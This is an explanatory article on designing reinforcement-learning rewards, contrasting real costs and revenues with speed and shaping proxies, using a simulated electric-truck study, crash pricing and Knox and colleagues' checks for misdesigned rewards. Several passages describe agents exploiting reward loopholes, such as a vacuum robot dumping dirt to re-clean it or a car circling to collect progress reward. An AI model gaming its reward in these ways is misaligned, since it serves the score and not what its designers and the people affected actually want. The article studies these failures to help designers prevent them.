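# Choosing a reward for an agent: real costs and revenues or simpler proxies

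## What a reward function is and why the choice matters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation and acts, and after each step it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so the designer defines the task mainly through the reward function, the formula that produces the rewards.

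Someone who wants an agent to haul freight by truck cheaply and safely can write the reward formula in two ways. It can add the real income from the trip (the freight payment) and subtract the real costs (electricity, wages and crash damage). Or it can reward something easier to measure that tends to go along with a good trip, such as speed or staying in lane. The two formulas can lead the agent to drive very differently. Designers face the same choice with agents that reorder stock, send out vehicles or run a shop.

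### A truck on 2.2 km of motorway

In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024) trained agents with both kinds of reward on the same simulated road. A 40-tonne electric truck with a top speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h) must cover 2,200 metres of motorway among 15 passenger cars.

About once a second the agent receives a list of observations: the truck's speed and lane, the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the position, speed and indicators of every vehicle within 200 metres. It then picks one of eight actions. It can follow at a gap of one, two or three seconds, raise or lower the desired speed by one metre per second, change lane to the left or right, or make no change. Conventional control software turns the choice into acceleration and steering. The policy is the rule that links each possible list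 of observations to an action, and training changes that rule. An attempt ends when the truck arrives, crashes or leaves the road, or after 500 steps.

Pathare and colleagues built two reward functions, one based on speed and safety and one based on the truck's total cost of operation, meaning running expenses such as energy, the driver and insurance. The table compares the first with the simplest version of the second.

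| Event | Speed-and-safety reward (points) | Cost-based reward (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Each second on the road | speed divided by top speed, so at most 1 | minus driver's time at 50 per hour, minus electricity at 0.50 per kWh |
| Lane change | −1 | 0 |
| Collision, near collision or leaving the road | −10 | −1,000 |
| Arrival | 100 divided by the trip time in seconds | +2.78 |

The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole trip, and the agent is trained to make it large. Summing can change what a reward encourages. A truck that holds 25 metres per second arrives after 88 seconds and gets one speed point each second, for a total of 88. A truck that holds 10 metres per second gets only 0.4 points each second, but it takes 220 seconds to arrive and so also ends with 88. Over a completed trip, the speed points therefore reward distance rather than speed. The incentive to drive faster has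 to come from the arrival bonus, which is tiny (about 1.1 points for the fast truck and 0.5 for the slow one), or from the discount factor.

Training multiplies a reward by the discount factor, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. Pathare and colleagues set it to 0.99. At the start of the trip, the fast truck's 88 points are then worth about 59 and the slow truck's about 36, so discounting favors the faster truck.

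Discounting also gives less weight to anything that comes late. In the euro column, an ideal trip at a steady 22 metres per second takes 100 seconds and costs 0.925 euros in electricity and 1.39 in driver's time. Pathare and colleagues added a 20% profit to get the payment of 2.78 euros, which leaves an undiscounted return of about 0.46. But because the payment comes at the end, discounting reduces it to about 37% of its face value, while the costs, which are spread along the way, are reduced only to about 63%.

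The arrival payment is also a sparse reward, one that comes rarely. An untrained agent picks its actions more or less at random. It incurs charges from the first second but receives no payment until the truck happens to reach the end of the road.

### What a reward can stand for

The true objective is what the people with a stake in the trip want, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the truck, it is something like delivering freight intact and on time, at a cost the haulier can afford, with nobody hurt. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list passengers, partner businesses, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, nearby residents and society at large among the possible stakeholders in a self-driving vehicle. They add that the weight each deserves depends on the vehicle and the region. They found no research on ways to measure how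 well a reward function matches all those interests.

An economic reward consists of actual costs and revenues in a currency. The right-hand column of the table is an economic reward, or close to one. Its 1,000 euros for a collision are the own-risk payment, the part of an insurance claim that the insured pays. This amount leaves out the insurer's part, as well as the injuries and the traffic jam behind the wreck, which are external costs because they fall on someone other than the party whose money the formula counts. The formula also assigns 1,000 euros to a near collision, although that normally leads to no claim and costs the haulier nothing, and it includes a driver's wage even though the truck drives itself. The numbers aren't useless, but a currency amount can itself be a proxy, because it covers the costs that someone chose to include, at prices that someone chose.

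A proxy reward is based on something easy to measure that usually goes along with the true objective. In the truck example, the proxy is speed, which works fairly well as long as the costs include the driver's wage. At the prices in the table, the cheapest steady speed on an empty road is about 28 metres per second, which is above the truck's top speed, so driving flat out earns the most points and also costs the least. If the wage is removed, as it might be for a haulier without drivers, speed becomes a poor proxy, because air drag grows with the square of speed and the electricity cost is lowest when the truck crawls.

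Reward shaping guides learning by adding extra rewards to the reward for outcomes. An earlier version of the cost-based formula included a penalty of 0.1, in no currency, for each lane change. The penalty guided the agent's driving but matched no cost that a haulier pays. Pathare and colleagues removed it when they wanted a formula with only actual costs and revenues. Proxies and shaping can be hard to tell apart. A reward for speed is a proxy when it is the agent's main reward, and shaping when a designer adds it to a reward for arrival to get the truck moving.

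### Outcomes, not means

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence, advises designers to base the measure of success on what they want to see in the world, rather than on how they think the agent should behave. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, its best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean again. Giving it a point for every clean square at every moment avoids this problem. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning contains almost the same rule, as Knox and colleagues note. It adds that designers who know something about good behaviour should put that knowledge into the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of how promising each situation is.

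The lane-change penalty shows why. Knox and colleagues point out that a similar penalty in a published driving reward would discourage a car from changing lanes to get away from a pedestrian or vehicle that is behaving unpredictably. Staying in lane is usually good driving, but the penalty also applies when it isn't. The general problem, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

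Knox and colleagues argue that a correctly weighted electricity cost would have almost no effect on crashes, because a crash costs so much more than the energy. They are answering the objection that real costs have the same defect as shaping reward, since an agent that pays for electricity might fail to accelerate out of danger. They add that giving up some of one real outcome for more of another can raise the total, as the designer wanted, whereas giving up real outcomes to collect shaping reward can lower it. This is the best argument for economic rewards, but it holds only for outcomes that are included in the reward and priced correctly. An own-risk payment, for example, is a poor measure of the cost of a collision between a 40-tonne truck and a family car.

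Designers break the rule anyway, because an agent can struggle to learn from outcomes alone. In driving, much of what matters becomes known only at the end, when the vehicle has arrived or has not, and it is hard to work out which of several hundred earlier decisions deserves the credit. A reward at every step gives the learning algorithm something to work with straight away. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving and found that 13 clearly used shaping. The designers rewarded, for example, keeping near the centre of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 closely and found that none of the designers had explained which part of the reward was the real objective and which part was there to guide learning. It is easy to see why designers use shaping, since the truck trained on the plain euro amounts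 mostly crawled along until its time ran out.

### What "human expectations" might mean

Despite these difficulties, Pathare and colleagues write that training with realistic reward functions can lead to "policies that are more aligned with human expectations". They make this claim in a single sentence of a passage about training methods and do not define the expectations. Their results cover arrivals, crashes, speeds, energy and driver costs, but include no human judgement of the driving. The closest they come to a definition is an earlier remark that the cost-based reward gives the agent goals similar to those of a human truck driver. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), the same three researchers, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, conceded that the earlier agents had learned stable behaviour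 from simple safety rewards but had struggled when several objectives were introduced at once. They still expressed safety, time and energy in money. The claim about human expectations therefore remains plausible but untested, and testing it requires deciding what counts as an expectation.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) formally defines a misspecified reward function in terms of expectations. An expectation has three parts: a set of situations, a comparison such as "equal to" or "greater than", and a number between 0 and 1. Together they limit how often the agent may or must be in those situations, with later visits counting for less. For the truck, "wrecked, equal to, 0" is one expectation and "at the destination, greater than, 0" is another. A reward function is misspecified if some optimal policy for it violates at least one expectation, even if the function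 looks right to the person who wrote it.

Their smallest example has two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state, and a supervisor who has mixed up the switches. Any reward that looks right to this supervisor sends the agent to the unsafe state. Their rewards depend on a situation and an action, so here the agent can only be rewarded for pressing a switch. A reward for being in the safe state would still lead the agent there despite the mix-up, which is a point in favour of the textbook rule.

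The definition specifies the form of an expectation but not its source. There are at least three possible sources, and they can lead to different following distances for the truck. A driver who is late may follow the car ahead at one second, but when comparing two recordings, the same driver may well prefer the truck that keeps three seconds. The law also has requirements, which apply regardless of what the driver does or prefers.

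What people prefer when they compare two outcomes is the easiest of these to ask about. It is also different from how they behave. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the common assumption that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars and defensive drivers want defensive ones, and found that people tended to prefer a car significantly more defensive than their own driving. A survey of 352 people at Florida Atlantic University came out the same way: most wanted a less aggressive version of themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021). There was an exception. People who already trusted such technology wanted a car that matched their own driving, as the researchers explain in Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More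 or Less Like Them?*

People may also misjudge their own driving habits. In the simulator experiment in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most subjects preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic, and only some preferred a style like their own. The results also fitted an earlier finding that drivers like what they believe to be their own style, whatever their actual style is. All of this evidence concerns people in cars. A freight truck may carry no passenger, and the people best placed to compare its manoeuvres are the haulier paying for the trip and the drivers alongside. Still, the difference between how people drive and what they prefer matters for anyone who would take recorded human driving as the standard, because an agent that copied it perfectly could drive in a way those same people dislike.

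The remaining candidate, law and duty to others, is the hardest to express as a sum of money. Russell and Norvig want their imaginary automated taxi to make a safe, fast, legal and comfortable trip and to maximise profits, and they note that some of these goals obviously conflict. Knox and colleagues considered representing obedience to the law in a reward by the penalties for breaking it. These penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes time in prison. There is no obvious way to convert them into a common unit, and they leave out much of the harm to other people. If a reward subtracts only the expected fine for speeding, a policy that breaks the speed limit will have the higher return whenever the time saved is worth more than that fine.

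## How to put costs and revenues into a reward

A reward is a single number, but the outcomes of a journey come in many units, such as minutes, kilowatt-hours, fines and injuries. Designers usually multiply each outcome by a weight and add up the results. They often find the weights by trial and error, because nobody has a principled way to weigh a minute against an injury. Knox and colleagues propose converting every outcome into money instead, so that the designer can simply add the amounts. The reward for a trip is then the change it makes to expected net profit, summed over all stakeholders. Other researchers had already measured reward in currency for financial tasks, such as trading shares or collecting taxes, but Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a self-driving vehicle that way.

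Prices are weights too, but they come from outside the simulator. An electricity price comes from a bill, so someone who has never seen the agent can check it. If a designer instead adjusts a weight until the agent drives well, that weight is fitted to one agent in one simulator.

The designer lists everyone the agent's behaviour affects and what can happen to them, gives each outcome a price, and adds up the prices. Since the agent receives a reward at every step, each amount also needs a per-step version that adds up to the right total for the trip. This is easy with money because a wage of 1.4 cents a second, for example, adds up to the wage bill.

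Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* sketches a similar procedure but takes the weights from human judgement. The designer picks the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, combines them in a weighted sum, and tunes the weights until the sum ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, as the designer would. Knox adds that the field has no best practices yet. The two approaches combine quite well, because the designer can start with weights based on prices and use human rankings to find the bad ones. For example, if a formula gives a crash a higher total than a cancelled trip, at least one of its prices is wrong.

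### The truck's reward, term by term

Pathare and colleagues priced the outcomes for one stakeholder, the haulier. The haulier pays 50 euros an hour for the driver, 0.50 euros per kWh for electricity and 1,000 euros for a crash, and receives 2.78 euros on arrival.

The driver's time is the easiest term, because it costs the same each second whatever the truck does. The electricity term depends on the energy used, which is force times distance. On a flat road, the force from the motor has three parts. Rolling resistance is the truck's weight times a coefficient of 0.005, which for 40 tonnes comes to 1,962 newtons at any speed. Air drag is half the product of the drag coefficient (0.36), the frontal area (10 square metres), the air density (1.225 kilograms per cubic metre) and the speed squared, which comes to 2.205 times the speed squared. The last part is mass times acceleration, which is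 zero at a steady speed. In the published formula, this part turns negative when the truck brakes, which credits the haulier with all the kinetic energy the truck loses. A real electric truck recovers only some of it.

The payment on arrival is calculated from the cost of an ideal trip at a steady 22 metres per second. At that speed, the drag is about 1,067 newtons and the total force about 3,029 newtons. Travelling 2,200 metres therefore takes 6.66 million joules, or 1.85 kWh, which costs 0.925 euros. The driver's time brings the cost to 2.315 euros, and adding the 20% profit gives a payment of 2.78 euros.

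That payment is the least realistic number in the formula. No customer agreed to it, and it is based on an ideal trip with no traffic and no acceleration. Getting 40 tonnes from a standstill to 22 metres per second takes about 2.7 kWh, which is more energy than the whole ideal trip uses. In simulated traffic, electricity and driver's time cost 3.58 euros per trip with an agent that reached its destination almost every time, and 3.85 euros with the simulator's own driving model. A haulier earning 2.78 euros per trip would lose money in both cases. A designer with access to the haulier's accounts would use the actual freight rate.

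### The cheapest speed

Driving faster saves wages and costs electricity, so for any set of prices there is a speed that makes the trip cheapest. At a steady speed *v* on an empty, flat road, with *W* for the wage per second and *p* for the price of a joule of electricity:

cost per metre = *W*/*v* + *p* × (1,962 + 2.205 × *v*²)

At the cheapest speed, going slightly faster saves as much in wages as it adds in electricity. Setting the slope of the formula to zero gives *v*³ = *W* / (2 × 2.205 × *p*). Dividing 50 euros per hour by 0.50 euros per kWh gives 100 kilowatts, so *W*/*p* is 100,000 watts and *v*³ is about 22,676. The cheapest speed is therefore about 28.3 metres per second (102 km/h), which is above the truck's limit of 25 metres per second. The table shows the formula's results for the 2,200-metre trip.

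| Steady speed (m/s) | Driver (euros) | Electricity (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.04 | 0.75 | 2.79 |
| 20 | 1.53 | 0.87 | 2.40 |
| 25 (the truck's limit) | 1.22 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| 28.3 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 2.22 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 2.24 |

Costs barely change near the minimum, and the cube root reduces the effect of a wrong price on the cheapest speed. Halving the wage lowers that speed by only about a fifth. The wage would have to fall from 50 to about 34 euros an hour before the cheapest speed dropped below the truck's limit, so a designer who got the wage wrong by a quarter would still have the truck drive at its limit.

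In their 2026 study, Pathare and colleagues reported a cheapest speed of 24.04 metres per second, just under the limit, at a cost of 3.68 euros for 3,000 metres. They kept the same wage and electricity price. The cheapest speed changed almost entirely because they raised the drag coefficient from 0.36 to 0.6. They also lowered the air density slightly, to 1.2, and together the two changes raise the 2.205 in the formula to 3.6. The new truck was also heavier, at 44 tonnes, with a rolling coefficient of 0.006. This made the trip more expensive but didn't affect the cheapest speed, because rolling resistance costs the same per metre at any speed. Whether the truck should drive as fast as allowed therefore depended on the drag coefficient, which few people would think of as part of the reward.

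All of this holds for an empty road. In traffic, speed can also cause crashes, and the price of a crash matters more than the wage. Driving at 25 metres per second instead of 20 saves about 15 cents per trip. If a crash costs 1,000 euros, the faster speed has the higher return as long as it causes less than one extra crash in about 6,500 trips.

### The price of a crash

The haulier's own-risk payment (insurance excess) of 1,000 euros is a poor measure of the harm done. The US regulator of commercial trucks and buses publishes estimates of this harm, which it uses to judge safety rules. Its *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) puts the average cost of a large-truck crash, in 2023 dollars, at $49,398 if nobody is hurt, $326,810 if someone is injured and about $15.2 million if someone dies. These totals include medical care, lost work, legal and emergency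 services, property damage and traffic jams, plus an amount for pain and lost quality of life.

Even the crash without injuries costs more than 40 times the amount in the truck's reward. If the reward used the figure for an injury crash, saving 15 cents per trip by driving faster would be worthwhile only if it caused no more than about one extra crash in two million trips.

Using a single price for every crash also makes a scrape cost as much as a death. Braking before an unavoidable collision then doesn't reduce the agent's crash penalty, even if it would make the injuries less severe. Prices that rise with the severity of the injuries would give the agent a reason to brake, provided the simulator can estimate that severity.

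### The value of a statistical life

Most of the cost of a fatal crash comes from the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) defines this as how much more people would willingly pay for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. In an example from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2021), each of 10,000 people is willing to pay 1,000 dollars to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay 10 million dollars, and one fewer of them would be expected to die, so the value of a statistical life is 10 million dollars. For injuries, FMCSA multiplies the value by a fraction, from 0.003 for a minor injury to 0.593 for a critical one.

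According to DOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), analysts in the 1960s and 1970s used a simpler measure, pricing a death at the victim's expected earnings. Many people thought this was too low, because families and friends don't value a person mainly for earning capacity.

Economists now infer the value mostly from wages. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, call the extra pay for dangerous jobs the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own safety. Researchers compare the pay of riskier and safer jobs and use statistics to separate the effect of danger from other influences on pay. Some follow workers who change jobs, so that they can compare the same person's pay in different jobs. Other researchers look at purchases, such as safer cars, bicycle helmets and smoke detectors, or ask people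 in surveys what they would pay to reduce a risk.

Each method has weaknesses, as DOT acknowledges. Workers may misjudge how dangerous a job is. Someone who buys a 50-dollar helmet might have been willing to pay 200 for it, so the price doesn't measure what the safety was worth to them. Survey answers are hypothetical, and the amounts people name often don't grow in proportion to the risk, though they should if the answers measured the value of safety.

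For its 2013 figure, DOT found 15 wage studies that used a complete count of US workplace deaths, discarded six and averaged the other nine, which gave $9.1 million. It discarded two because their results, about $22 million and $36 million, were implausibly high, a judgement that requires some prior idea of the right answer. It discarded another because it covered only people who drive for a living, which made it too narrow for a national figure, though it might have been useful to someone designing a truck's reward. DOT has since adjusted the average for inflation and rising incomes. Knox and colleagues quote the 2020 value, $11.6 million. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page that the department has since updated, gives $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. European official figures have been roughly a third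 to a sixth of the American ones, so the designer's choice of which country's guidance to follow can change the value more than years of inflation.

Many people object to putting a price on life. DOT replies that the figure values reductions in risk, not life as such. In practice, a designer who leaves out a price for death still sets one implicitly. The truck's reward has no term for a death, so a fatal crash costs the agent 1,000 euros.

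A better objection is that the figure applies only to small risks. Someone may pay 1,000 dollars to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, but nobody on an ordinary income can pay 5 million dollars to remove a risk of 1 in 2. DOT therefore warns against using the same value for much larger risks. The figure suits choosing the truck's cruising speed, which spreads a tiny risk over everyone on the road, but it is a poor guide when the truck is about to hit a particular pedestrian.

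Richer people can pay more for safety, so an agent whose prices followed income would have a reason to take its risks in poor neighbourhoods. DOT avoids this unfairness by using one national value regardless of age, income or means of transport. A single value doesn't solve the problem of consent. A worker who takes a dangerous job at least receives extra pay, but a cyclist next to the truck receives nothing and never agreed to the risk. If the reward is a sum over all stakeholders, an action that harms the cyclist can still score well whenever the gains to everyone else are large enough. I find no answer to this within the method, which is a reason to combine prices with firm limits on what the agent may do.

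The estimates are also uncertain. HHS recommends low, central and high values, and DOT asks its analysts for a range too. A reward designer can train an agent with each of the three values and compare how the agents drive. If they all drive alike, the uncertainty makes no practical difference.

### Whose costs count

Uncertainty can also lead an institution to drop a price. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the harm to health from fine particles and ozone. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the agency called its past estimates of avoided deaths and illnesses too uncertain. The change came in a rule that weakened pollution limits for power plant turbines, according to OPB's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). Kip Viscusi, who helped develop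 the government's system for pricing health risks more than four decades ago, told reporters that a value of zero for expected lives saved was "unprecedented", according to Planet Detroit. Leaving an outcome unpriced in a sum of costs and benefits has the same effect as pricing it at zero, and uncertainty about its value does not justify that estimate.

The same thing happens in a reward when Pathare and colleagues count only the haulier's money, which gives injuries to other people, delays and pollution a price of zero. There is a case for this, since the haulier pays for the truck, its costs are easy to verify, and hauliers already run their businesses on such accounts. But a human driver also wants to avoid killing anyone, regardless of the wage. The agent has only the reward, so any harm that a driver would have avoided out of conscience now needs a price or a rule against it.

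Counting everyone's money changes which terms the formula contains as well as their size. The customer pays the 2.78 euros of freight revenue that the haulier receives, so the payment cancels out and leaves the value of the delivery to the customer. The wage cancels out in the same way and leaves the cost of the driver's time, which is zero if the truck has no driver. The full damage from a crash replaces the insurance excess. The formula also includes delays to other road users, and DOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* provides an official way to price them. Counting the time of drivers stuck behind the truck can favour a higher speed, while counting the full harm from crashes can favour a lower one.

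A designer should count either the haulier's costs and revenues or everyone's, because mixing the two can count the same loss twice. Knox and colleagues describe a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which include the damage to the vehicle. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other property, and repairs, then dropping the repairs because the repair penalty already covers them.

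### Comfort, the law and half a journey

Some outcomes have no bill and no official price. Knox and colleagues consider a passenger whose car brakes later than the passenger would like. The car had detected the obstacle and nothing happened, but the passenger was briefly afraid. The designer could ask passengers to rate each ride, though ratings are biased and people tire of surveys. Knox and colleagues suggest looking at whether passengers use the service again, which can also be converted into money as lost fares. But a passenger with no other way to get home will use the service again even after a frightening ride. Repeat use also doesn't measure the fear of people who aren't customers, and in the truck example the frightened person is likely to be the driver of the car in front.

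Lawbreaking is harder to price. Penalties mix fines with prison time, and the designer needs a list of traffic laws and penalties for every region where the vehicle drives. If the designer also counts the harm that a law is meant to prevent, there is another risk of double counting, since the price of a collision may already include that harm.

Knox and colleagues show that progress towards the destination is harder to put into a reward than it looks. Suppose the reward is the share of the route that the car completes, so a full trip earns 1. One car always stops halfway. Another completes half of its trips and never sets off on the rest. Both earn 0.5 on average, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use a service that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway to work.

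Pricing every kilometre equally is a mistake, because a passenger stranded halfway may be worse off than one who never left home. How much worse depends on the errand. Knox and colleagues compare a trip to a pharmacy for urgent medicine with a trip to the same shop for a snack. The car usually has no information about the purpose of a trip, although passengers could choose to indicate when arriving is especially important.

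The truck's reward gets this comparison right because it pays only on arrival. With the ideal trip's figures, a truck that always stops halfway loses at least 1.16 euros each time, while one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest at no cost earns about 0.23 euros on average. But the formula treats a load stranded 100 metres from the depot the same as one stranded a kilometre away, even though the first is much easier to rescue. A more realistic version would subtract the cost of recovering the truck and any compensation for late delivery, which the haulier could look up in its contracts.

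## How to test a reward before any training

A reward function gives every possible trip a return, so a designer can test it by making up a few trips, calculating their returns by hand and checking whether the better trips have higher returns. This takes minutes, whereas training a truck agent for a million steps took Pathare and colleagues about three and a half to four hours. After training, it may also be hard to tell whether bad driving comes from the reward or the learning algorithm.

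Knox and colleagues turned this idea into eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, and one that fails any of the last four needs a closer look.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Failing it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how the agent behaves rather than for what happens, with no argument that they are harmless | a fault |
| 2. Wrong order | Two trips that people rank one way and the returns rank the other way | a fault |
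| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | A crash risk that people would refuse, but at which driving still has a higher return than staying parked | a fault |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the return, such as driving in circles to collect a progress reward repeatedly | a fault |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about that the formula leaves out | a warning |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms that count the same outcome | a warning |
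| 7. Trial and error | A formula that the designer adjusted until the agent performed well | a warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or what ends an attempt | a warning |

The loophole check is the only one that normally needs a trained agent. The designer notices odd behaviour in a trip, then compares that trip's return with the return of the same trip without the behaviour. If the worse trip has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Without a trained agent, the designer can make the same comparison but has to imagine the odd behaviour.

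Knox and colleagues tried the checks on the 19 self-driving publications in their review, published from 2017 to 2020. These included every paper on reinforcement learning for self-driving that they could find in the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from specialist driving venues. They studied ten closely, and for nine of those they had to ask the researchers for missing details. Eight of the ten used shaped rewards, and none of the eight included an argument that the shaping was safe. One of the papers reported that its racing cars failed to take the best line around the track, partly because the shaping rewarded them for staying in the middle.

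### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The most powerful method Knox knows of, according to Knox's lecture, is to check whether a reward ranks trips in the wrong order. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Hardly anyone would choose the crash. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

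The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gave the car one point for each metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a 1 km route, a car that crashed halfway earned about 501 points, while one that stayed parked earned none.

Under the truck's cost-based reward, a crash halfway scores about −1,001 euros and standing still until time runs out scores −6.94, so the crash correctly scores lower. Under the speed-and-safety reward, a truck that crashes halfway earns 44 speed points and loses 10 for the crash, for a total of 34, while a parked truck gets 0. Any crash after the first 250 metres scores higher than staying parked.

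An agent trained on a reward that fails this check may still learn to avoid crashes. The agent that Pathare and colleagues trained on the speed-and-safety reward reached its destination on 97.8% of trips and crashed or left the road on only 1.6%. Arriving is worth about 89 points, so a truck that is already moving still scores much higher by avoiding a crash. But the reward is a bad guide to whether to drive at all, for example on an icy road where a careful driver would stop.

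These findings are several years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the calculations on newer rewards. Later reviews classify reward terms instead. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that the simplest crash penalties ignore severity and that nine publications left out comfort entirely, which would be a warning under the missing-outcomes check. They also called for a framework for validating rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many of the same kinds of term, including rewards for smooth steering and for heading in the right direction. It also lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a car would receive even while parked.

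Abouelazm and colleagues describe another pair of trips to compare, in which an obstacle blocks the road and the car either waits or hits it. If the reward subtracts something for every second of waiting, a long enough wait scores worse than the crash. The truck's reward handles this comparison well, because at 1.4 cents a second the truck would have to wait 20 hours before the wages exceeded the 1,000 euros for a crash.

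Hand-picked trips can miss a bad case, so some researchers use a program to search for one. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as a small machine that moves between states, with safety ranked above progress and progress above comfort. A model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours for violations of a rule, then tests the reward together with a model of the vehicle. One rule is that the car can't make up for lost safety reward with other rewards. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the example, and the designer can repair the reward before training. The result can be wrong if the model of the vehicle is inaccurate, and the check can miss problems that the list of rules doesn't cover.

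### How much crash risk a reward accepts

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. Real driving is a gamble between arriving and crashing, however, so Knox and colleagues also asked how likely a crash must be before staying parked has the higher return. The crash risk at which the two are equal is the indifference point. If *p* is the chance of success, it satisfies

*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash)

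where *G* is the return of each trip. Rearranging gives

*p* = (*G*(parked) − *G*(crash)) / (*G*(success) − *G*(crash))

and the crash risk is 1 − *p*. To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted it into kilometres per crash. At the indifference point there are *p*/(1 − *p*) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half the route. So

kilometres per crash = (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × length of the route

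One of the two surviving rewards was for crossing a junction. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a crash, and it gains 1 point for getting across. Waiting out the 20-second limit gives −1, a four-second crossing gives 0.8, and a crash halfway gives −10.1. The formula gives *p* = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, so driving has a higher return than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. At that rate, with a crossing of about 20 metres, the car would crash every 0.11 km.

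The other reward was the strictest of the nine, and it accepts a crash every 1.02 km. (The appendix prints a return of −515.71 for its crash, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and only that number produces the 1.02 km.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crashes of American drivers. Drivers aged 50 to 60 go furthest between crashes, and those aged 16 and 17 go the shortest distance. For drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, they multiplied that group's crash rate by 37, an estimate of how much a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more raises the risk. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers.

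The comparison is a bit unfair to some of the rewards. One came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, and measuring distance per crash makes a short, dangerous manoeuvre look worse than ordinary driving, which includes many easy kilometres. But neither point comes close to explaining a 2,000-fold difference, and nobody would cross a junction with a one-in-six risk of crashing.

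### The truck's break-even crash rate

The figures below are a new calculation from the prices published by Pathare and colleagues, who did not work out an indifference point for their truck. An ideal trip returns about 0.46 euros. A crash halfway costs 1,000 euros plus half the running costs, so it returns about −1,001.16 euros.

The return for staying parked depends on whether the driver is paid to wait. An attempt can last 500 seconds, and the wage for that time is 6.94 euros. If the haulier cancels the trip instead, parking is free and the return is 0. The table gives both cases, with the crash price that would bring the truck up to the standard of drunk teenage drivers and of sober ones. Based on the factor of 2,000, drunk teenagers crash roughly once per 2,000 km. Dividing their crash rate by 37 gives roughly one crash per 75,000 km for sober teenagers.

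| | Driver is paid to wait | Parking is free |
|---|---|---|
| Return for staying parked | −6.94 euros | 0 euros |
| Crash risk per trip at the indifference point | 0.74% | 0.046% |
| Distance per crash | about 300 km | about 4,700 km |
| Crash price that matches a drunk 16–17-year-old | about 6,700 euros | about 420 euros |
| Crash price that matches a sober 16–17-year-old | about 250,000 euros | about 16,000 euros |

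The free-parking case is easy to check without the formula, since a truck that makes 46 cents a trip needs about 2,150 successful trips to pay for one crash. When the driver is paid to wait, each completed trip also avoids a loss of 6.94 euros, so far fewer trips make up for a crash. The time limit is only a setting in the simulation, but it affects how often the truck can crash before parking has the higher return. A limit of 1,000 seconds would almost double that crash rate.

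Both versions are far stricter than the nine rewards in the survey. With the driver paid to wait, driving still scores better than parking at up to about seven times the crash rate of a drunk teenager. With free parking, the limit falls below the drunk teenager's crash rate but is still about 16 times a sober teenager's. The comparison is rough because the reward also deducts 1,000 euros for near collisions, which police statistics don't include.

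More realistic prices would fix most of this. The US truck regulator puts the average cost of a crash without injuries at 49,398 dollars, well above the 16,000 euros needed when parking is free. If the driver is paid to wait, the price of a crash needs to be closer to the regulator's figure for a crash with injuries, 326,810 dollars.

The ideal trip understates the cost of driving, though. In simulated traffic a trip cost 3.58 euros, so even one without a crash loses 80 cents. If parking is free, staying parked then has a higher return than driving at any crash rate. If the driver is paid to wait, the indifference point moves to about one crash per 360 km. A freight payment that is slightly too low can thus make a reward look very safe when it just discourages work.

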